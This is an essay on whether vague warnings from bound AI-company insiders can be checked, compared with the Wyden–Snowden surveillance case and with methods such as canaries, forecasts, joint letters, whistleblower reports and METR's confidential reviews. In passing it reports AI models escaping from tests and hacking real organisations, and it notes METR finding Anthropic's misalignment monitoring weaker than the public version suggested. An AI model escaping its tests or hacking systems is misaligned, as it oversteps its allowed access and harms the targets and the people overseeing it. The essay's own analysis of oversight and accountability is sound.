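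*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra by the time the article appeared. So the revelation about the emails can't have caused either decision. The attacks had done much more to change the company's behaviour than the employees' warning had.

### "They will be stunned and they will be angry"

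The closest parallel outside AI is a warning about surveillance. Democratic senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado learned on the Senate Intelligence Committee how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, the law that expanded its surveillance powers after the 11 September 2001 attacks. On 26 May 2011, as the Senate prepared to renew parts of the law, Wyden told his colleagues that when Americans found out how their government had secretly interpreted it, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". *Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (2011), published by his office, includes the full speech.

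Wyden explained his vagueness in a July 2013 speech, *Remarks As Prepared for Delivery for the Center for American Progress*. He said Senate rules on classified information had barred him from giving specifics, and joked that senators weren't even allowed to "tap the truth out in Morse code". The Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say on the floor, but the Senate can punish members who reveal secrets, and Wyden would probably have lost his place on the committee for doing so.

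Wyden couldn't describe the programme, but he named the law and said that the secret was its interpretation, not an operation abroad. He and Udall proposed an amendment that mentioned a secret report the intelligence committees had received on 2 February 2011. *Wyden and Udall Want Obama to Admit to Secret Collection Program* (2011), a post on the blog emptywheel, worked out from the amendment's wording that the government was collecting intelligence under a reading of the act so broad that the text didn't really support it. The American Civil Liberties Union requested records about section 215, the part of the act that lets investigators demand business records, but says the Justice Department refused to release the secret interpretation.

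Congress was not persuaded. The same day, the Senate voted 72 to 23 and the House 250 to 153 to renew the expiring provisions for four years. Wyden had withdrawn the amendment in return for committee hearings and the chance of a later vote.

Missing details can't fully explain this result, because some senators had heard them. Wyden and Udall had met Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, and several colleagues the night before. In Congressional Record's *Senate Colloquy on Secret Law* (2011), Feinstein said they had made their points "with specificity". She called the issue serious but supported the surveillance powers, which she thought had made the country safer. She and Wyden seem to have known much the same facts and disagreed about whether those facts were a scandal. But Wyden said many members of Congress had no idea how the government was interpreting the law they were renewing.

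Officials also gave the public false reassurance. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, said in 2012 that "we don't hold data on U.S. citizens". At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it didn't, or not knowingly. Wyden's staff had sent him the question the day before, and afterwards asked his office to correct the answer, but it declined. Anyone who believed these plain denials over a vague warning would have been misled.

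### What Snowden's documents changed

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The first was a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records daily. The government soon acknowledged that it was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under section 215. That section let investigators demand records "relevant" to an investigation, and a secret court had accepted that practically everyone's phone records qualified. Snowden later said that Clapper's answer to Wyden had been his breaking point, although he had first contacted journalists some months earlier.

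The documents showed that the senators had been right about the secret interpretation. Wyden's prediction about the public was only partly right. In a Pew Research Center poll taken within days of the first report, 56 percent of Americans said it was acceptable for the NSA to track phone records to investigate terrorism, and 41 percent said it wasn't. By January 2014, after months of further disclosures, 53 percent disapproved of the government's collection of phone and internet data and 40 percent approved.

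Wyden preferred to cite a Quinnipiac poll from July 2013, which he said showed a "huge swing". Voters said by 45 to 40 percent that anti-terrorism policies went too far in restricting civil liberties. In January 2010, 63 percent had said the policies didn't go far enough, and 25 percent that they went too far. The earlier poll came just after a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day, so some of the swing probably came from fear wearing off.

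Congress also moved slowly. In July 2013 the House rejected an amendment to defund the bulk collection of phone records by 217 votes to 205, a close result for a programme that few members had discussed in public two months earlier. In 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, by 338 votes to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. The act ended the bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies, but the government could still request particular records with a court's approval. It also required the government to review important secret court opinions for release, which was close to what Wyden and Udall had been asking for.

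The documents weren't the only reason for the reform. A federal appeals court had ruled in May 2015 that section 215 didn't authorise the programme, though the plaintiffs relied on what Snowden had revealed. The provisions renewed in 2011 were also about to expire, so Congress had to vote if it wanted to keep them.

### Why late details mattered more in one case

That expiry date may be the most important difference between the senators and OpenAI's board. When the facts about surveillance came out, Congress still had a decision to make by a deadline. When Toner gave her examples, there was no further vote on Altman's job, and she was no longer on the board to call one. Kahn's report came out after OpenAI had disbanded the team.

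The later evidence also differed in quality. The government admitted that the court order was genuine, so people could immediately debate whether the programme was justified. Much of the evidence about Altman at OpenAI is what colleagues remember him saying, and he disputes what it means. Kahn's sources agreed on the main facts, but they were anonymous and had no budget figures to show.

The senators' record also counts against the sceptic's argument that insiders would break their agreements if they really believed something terrible was happening. Wyden believed it, yet he obeyed the secrecy rules for years, and he was right about the facts. But he could pursue the matter in private by giving Feinstein the specifics and pressing for hearings. A researcher who leaves an AI company usually has no committee to take such concerns to.

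### Warnings nobody can score

After Snowden's disclosures, Common Dreams' *When Wyden and Udall Talk NSA, Pay Close Attention* (2013) argued that the senators' earlier warnings were a reason to take their new hints seriously. This is sensible because the same people were speaking about the same agencies under the same rules. Their record is a much weaker reason to believe a stranger who leaves Anthropic or OpenAI.

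It would be just as risky to conclude from these cases that vague warnings are usually right. These cases are well known because the details came out. A warning that nobody ever explains can't be counted as right or wrong.

Judging insiders only by the warnings whose details later came out can badly distort their track record. As an invented example, suppose insiders issue 100 vague warnings, of which 30 are well founded. Details eventually come out for 20 of those 30, because there is a scandal for reporters to find, but for only 5 of the 70 baseless ones. Of the 25 explained warnings, 20 were right, so the success rate appears to be 80 percent when it is actually 30 percent.

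The distortion can also make warnings look less reliable than they are. If companies hide damaging facts but quickly publish records that clear them, details might come out for 3 of the 30 sound warnings and 21 of the 70 baseless ones. The apparent success rate would then be about 13 percent. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to the truth for AI companies.

Wyden's own speech had the same weakness. He told senators that secret interpretations of the law always come out, and as evidence he described four earlier scandals, including the CIA's spying on Americans and the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran. His list could not include any secrets that officials had managed to keep.

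Vague warnings are also hard to test once facts emerge, because a broad enough charge fits almost any facts. Any later failure at OpenAI would seem to support Leike's line about shiny products, and no amount of good conduct in 2026 would refute it. The senators took a bigger risk. According to *Secret Law*, an archived page from Wyden's office, they wrote to the Attorney General in 2012 that most Americans would be stunned by how secret court opinions had interpreted section 215. If the opinions had turned out to contain a dull, narrow reading, everyone would have seen that the senators had exaggerated.

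Of the 2026 warnings, Jacob Coxon's gives a date, the end of the decade, but it concerns what AI developers fear might happen, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if those fears hadn't come true by 2030. Mrinank Sharma's statement that the world is in peril can't be proved wrong by any outcome. To measure how reliable insiders are, someone would have to list their warnings as they were made, record what would confirm or refute each one, and keep the unresolved ones in the total. Nobody seems to have published such a list for people leaving AI companies.

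## How can a bound insider give listeners something to check?

An insider who can't reveal what happened inside a company can still say which agreements apply, argue from what the company has published, make a forecast, or sign a letter with colleagues. Each gives the public at least a little to check. The insider may also be able to take the evidence to an official or an outside reviewer, who could then examine far more facts, but the public usually hears only the verdict, or nothing.

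### Declaring who is free to speak

A *canary statement* is a public declaration that the speaker is not bound by a gag clause. If most people who aren't bound make one, listeners can suspect that those who stay silent are. The idea comes from companies that posted a notice saying the US National Security Agency had never ordered them to hand over customers' data. If such an order came and they were forbidden to mention it, they could take the notice down without saying anything.

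Shortly after Vox published OpenAI's exit papers, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* applied the idea to people. The post listed former OpenAI staff and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement, of whom only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. It invited anyone who wasn't bound to say so, and later updates added the answers. It focused on people whose jobs now included evaluating AI companies, such as officials at the American and British AI safety institutes. Three people in such roles reported that they had never signed, and Beth Barnes of METR reported that she had been released. The post then removed all four from its list of concerns.

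Silence is stronger evidence that someone is bound when more of the people who are free say so. Suppose OpenAI had released 450 of 500 signers. If 400 of them had said they were released, half of the 100 silent people would still have been bound. If only five had said so, 50 of the 495 silent people would have been bound, which is about 10 percent, the same as before anyone spoke.

The situation was probably much closer to the second case. Kelsey Piper commented under the post that she was confident OpenAI had released nearly everyone, because every former employee she had been in touch with said they had been released, and they had nothing obvious in common that the company could have used to select them. One released employee said that few had announced it because some were still deciding what to say, some feared other forms of retaliation, and most didn't want to attach their names to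 a controversy or had no wish to criticise OpenAI anyway. Silence is more informative when it comes from someone who runs safety tests or advises a government, since that person has a professional reason to clear the matter up.

A company could also try to prohibit the method in its contracts. Another commenter pointed out that warrant canaries work because the US government has much less power to make people lie than to make them keep quiet, and that private contracts may not have the same limit. Still, a company seems unlikely to sue a former employee for refusing to lie.

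A free person can easily make a canary statement, but it contains nothing about what the company did, and a person who is still bound can't honestly make one. Some bound people can at least say exactly what binds them. For example, listeners knew that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused OpenAI's exit agreement but was still under a confidentiality agreement, so they had no reason to hold missing internal details against him.

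In her own comment, Barnes mentioned a more ambitious idea that she credited to Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. A company would mark certain public statements as "underlined", and its staff could anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions to them. Suppose a fictional company, Northlake, underlined a promise to finish six weeks of testing before any release. The head of testing could dispute the promise without breaking a contract, because Northlake would have authorised such replies. If nobody disputed it, the silence would be reassuring. But Northlake would choose which statements to underline, and if only four people knew the test dates, anonymity wouldn't protect them much. No AI company seems to have adopted the idea.

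### Arguing from public facts

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic for nearly two years and led a research infrastructure team there. About three months after quitting, he argued in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company's good intentions had become a reason to cut corners. He wrote that staff who believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good can justify compromising on safety to keep it ahead.

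Zarkesh supported this by pointing to two changes at Anthropic that anyone can look up, and he linked to outside accounts of both. The company had removed its commitment to pause its capabilities work unilaterally under certain conditions. It had also reversed a decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI company keeps no record of what a business customer's staff type.

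A reader can confirm in a few minutes that the policies changed, but can't confirm Zarkesh's claim that competition was the reason. Anthropic might instead have decided that a unilateral pause would achieve nothing. To accept his explanation, the reader again has to rely on source credibility, though for a much smaller claim than "Anthropic is not acting responsibly". Where Zarkesh draws on private experience, he is about as vague as Jan Leike was. He writes that it disturbed him "how high the bar seemed to be" for decisions that might let Anthropic fall behind, but he doesn't describe any such decision.

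An insider can also explain why a public fact matters. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text. Few outsiders would have seen this as generous. Zarkesh explained that AI companies guard these figures unusually closely, and that OpenAI had released them with no assurance that its competitors would follow. He acknowledged that OpenAI might also expect to benefit from a system that paced AI development by this measure. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he criticised Dario Amodei for referring to the disclosure dismissively, and called his own earlier attitude to Sam Altman "far too cynical".

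Zarkesh also credited Anthropic with letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next big training run and moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Including these facts makes it harder to accuse him of choosing only the ones that suited him.

We don't know whether a contract limited what he could write, though a non-disparagement clause like OpenAI's old one could have forbidden much of the letter. The method's main weakness is that an outsider could have collected the same facts. If the worst thing an insider knows is secret, an argument from public sources won't reveal it.

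### Stating a probability

When Evan Hubinger backed Jacob Coxon's warning, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. A number like this lets listeners distinguish between people who might all call the risk "serious" but disagree about how likely it is. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about extinction, wrote in July 2026 that experts disagreed over whether AI had a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent.

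Hubinger's number is still nearly impossible to test. If he is right that the chance of catastrophe is about 10 percent, humanity will probably survive the decade. Survival to 2036 would be only about 1.1 times as likely if the risk were zero, so it would be weak evidence for zero over his estimate. If the catastrophe happened, nobody would be left to check his number.

Forecasts about nearer and smaller events are much easier to score. Suppose the person leaving Northlake publishes ten predictions for the next year, such as "Northlake will release a model before finishing the tests it promised", and gives each an 80 percent chance. If the events are independent and the percentages are right, about eight should come true, and there is less than a 1 percent chance that four or fewer will. A poor result would be good evidence that the speaker doesn't understand the company as well as they thought.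 The speaker mainly risks their reputation, although a forecast based on a secret release schedule gives away part of the schedule and might break a confidentiality agreement.

Publishing numbers also lets readers see what changes a speaker's mind. Kokotajlo had published his probabilities for several ways the world might handle advanced AI. In July 2026 he posted his old and new figures side by side and said he had become more hopeful largely because of a letter that staff at AI companies had just signed. He stressed that all the figures were guesses.

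### Signing a letter together

The letter was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, in case the world ever needs them, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user who saved a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list that day, counted 1,134 signatories. They included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a rough estimate that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, against 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. The estimate takes staff numbers from LinkedIn, so it could be well off.

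Readers could check who had signed and what jobs they held, but the signatories gave almost no facts about their companies. Their most informative statement was that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Outsiders can't see what a company believes, but Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, so readers had good reason to accept that the leaders of at least those two companies believed it.

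Much of the letter's vagueness was deliberate. Mowshowitz thought the drafters had made about the best available trade-off between how much a letter says and how many important people will sign it. Soares, whose criticism of the letter Mowshowitz reprints, argued that ordinary readers would take "address emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes break out of tests, while signatories could privately mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defended it. Contracts may have kept internal details out of the letter, but they can't explain this ambiguity, since people at these companies were already discussing extinction openly.

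The number of signatures on the letter overstates how much the signatories agreed on. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. At the other extreme, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the letter's website that the world was "locked in a deadly race". The comments are more informative than the letter about what each signatory believed, because each person had to choose their own words.

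Signing was also much safer than it had been in 2024. None of the four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter gave their names, whereas about three-quarters of the people on akrolsmir's list did. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the new letter, which made it easier to sign but also means that a signature reveals little about whether the signer thinks their employer is behaving badly. Coxon's name was on the list six weeks before he resigned, and nothing distinguished him from colleagues who merely thought some preparation would be sensible.

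The letter still gave politicians something to cite. A week later Congressman Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced his support in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026). He added the specifics that the signatories had left out, pointing to OpenAI and Anthropic models that had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations.

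### Reporting to officials

The person leaving Northlake could give a regulator the test dates and the written objection, which they couldn't safely include in a public statement. Whether the law would protect them from Northlake depends on where they work, what their job is and how bad the danger is.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers or using contracts to stop them. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues explain that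 a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards. The narrower definition would probably cover someone in the position of Leike, who ran a team that studied how to control dangerous AI, but not someone in the position of Coxon, who trained models. William Saunders testified that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's most advanced systems, but most engineers who noticed such a weakness would be outside the definition because dealing with it wasn't their job. They would still have California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

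The public learns very little from these reports. Under SB 53, they are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Attorney General will publish only an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. A reader might learn that employees had filed a dozen reports, but not which company they concerned or what was wrong.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold. It would protect employees of AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. They would only need to reasonably believe that the danger existed, and companies couldn't use arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep disputes private. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections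 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and told a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee, because most protection for private-sector workers depends on reporting a specific kind of wrongdoing. The proposed act would help in such a case, but it would protect reports to the government and inside the company, so the public would learn the content only if an official or a member of Congress released it.

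European rules protect more people, but generally only when they report a breach of the law. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report violations of the act. The directive protects former workers, contractors and job applicants as well as current staff. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so skipping a safety test could be a violation. Insiders can report confidentially to the European Commission's AI Office.

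The directive also protects people who go public if they have reported a breach and the authorities haven't acted in time, normally within three months, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent or obvious danger. This protection is close to the fourth principle in the Right to Warn letter. The directive probably doesn't help a researcher in San Francisco much, since it works through the national laws of EU countries.

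An insider can tell the public that they have filed a report, but listeners usually can't confirm it. For example, the SEC wouldn't tell reporters whether it had received the complaint about OpenAI's agreements. A report becomes useful to the public mainly when an official acts on it, because that official can demand documents the insider isn't allowed to share.

### Letting a reviewer see the evidence

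In a confidential review, an outsider reads the withheld evidence and publishes a conclusion. The listener then has to decide whether to trust the reviewer, rather than the insider or the company.

METR used this method in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report, which contained examples the public version left out. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

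The finding about monitoring identifies a type of failure, and the people who made it had read the details. But readers still can't judge whether the examples justified the conclusion.

A second review found a similar gap between the private and public versions. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning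 threshold.

Some critics don't think METR is independent enough for this work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't a meaningful check, because it is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would generally have to step aside.

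This objection weakens favourable verdicts much more than critical ones. Suppose a listener sees a 20 percent chance that Northlake neglects safety. An honest reviewer would criticise the company 80 percent of the time if it neglects safety and 10 percent of the time if it doesn't. A critical review should raise the listener's estimate to 67 percent, and a favourable one should lower it to 5 percent. Now suppose there is also an even chance that the reviewer is too friendly to ever criticise Northlake. A critical review still raises the estimate to 67 percent, because only an honest reviewer would have written it, but a favourable one lowers it only to 14 percent. By this reasoning, a reader who shares Gyges' doubts should discount METR's agreement that the risk was low, but take its criticism of the monitoring seriously.

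The terms of a review matter for the same reason. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing, and that they made minor changes in response to its feedback but changed no conclusions. But if a company vetoes a review, the public may never know it existed. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Such a disclosure works much like a canary statement, because readers learn how free the reviewers were to explain themselves. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report, METR (2025) also assessed the company's redactions and found them justified on balance and accurately marked.

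In December 2026, Britain's cyber security agency confirmed a different kind of claim that the public could not check. Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, because doing so could help attackers. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the US government had briefed the British agency, which considered the discovery new and valid. The agency also confirmed that the weakness concerned algorithms in current use, but it saw no immediate threat.

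A competent reviewer can determine whether a mathematical attack works, whereas METR had to judge whether incomplete evidence was good enough. But if the agency relied on someone else's briefing instead of checking the method itself, its statement would be weaker corroboration than it seemed. Even someone who trusted the agency completely wouldn't know which algorithm to stop using.

A departing employee usually can't arrange a confidential review, because the company would have to open its files. This may become easier for employees who stay. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and a role in reporting incidents. If the company keeps that commitment, a worried employee could show the evidence to an evaluator, who would then decide what to tell the public.

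### Ranking the methods

The table ranks the methods by how much an ordinary listener can check. The order is a judgement and assumes that the speaker uses each method well.

| Method | What anyone can check | What officials or reviewers can check | Cost to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument from public facts | All the facts, but not always the motives behind them | Little more | Strained friendships, and legal risk under a non-disparagement clause |
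| Forecast of near-term events | Whether it comes true | The reasons for it | Reputation, if it fails |
| Confidential review | The verdict, and the reviewer's independence | Whatever the company hands over | Little, but the company must agree |
| Joint letter | Who signed, and what they say they believe | Little more | Low if the employer approves, high if it doesn't |
| Canary statement | Usually only that the speaker made it | The speaker's contract | Very little for a free person |
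| Protected report | Usually nothing until an official acts | Every detail the speaker has | Possible retaliation, and a long wait |

Protected reports give the public the least to check, but they give officials or reviewers the most. An insider who cares more about getting the problem fixed than about persuading voters may therefore prefer a protected report.

An insider can also combine methods. The person leaving Northlake could give the Attorney General the test dates and the objection, and tell the public which agreements still apply. They could then point to Northlake's published promise of six weeks of testing and urge journalists to ask the company whether it kept that promise for Heron. Northlake could answer by publishing two dates, without the former employee having made either public.
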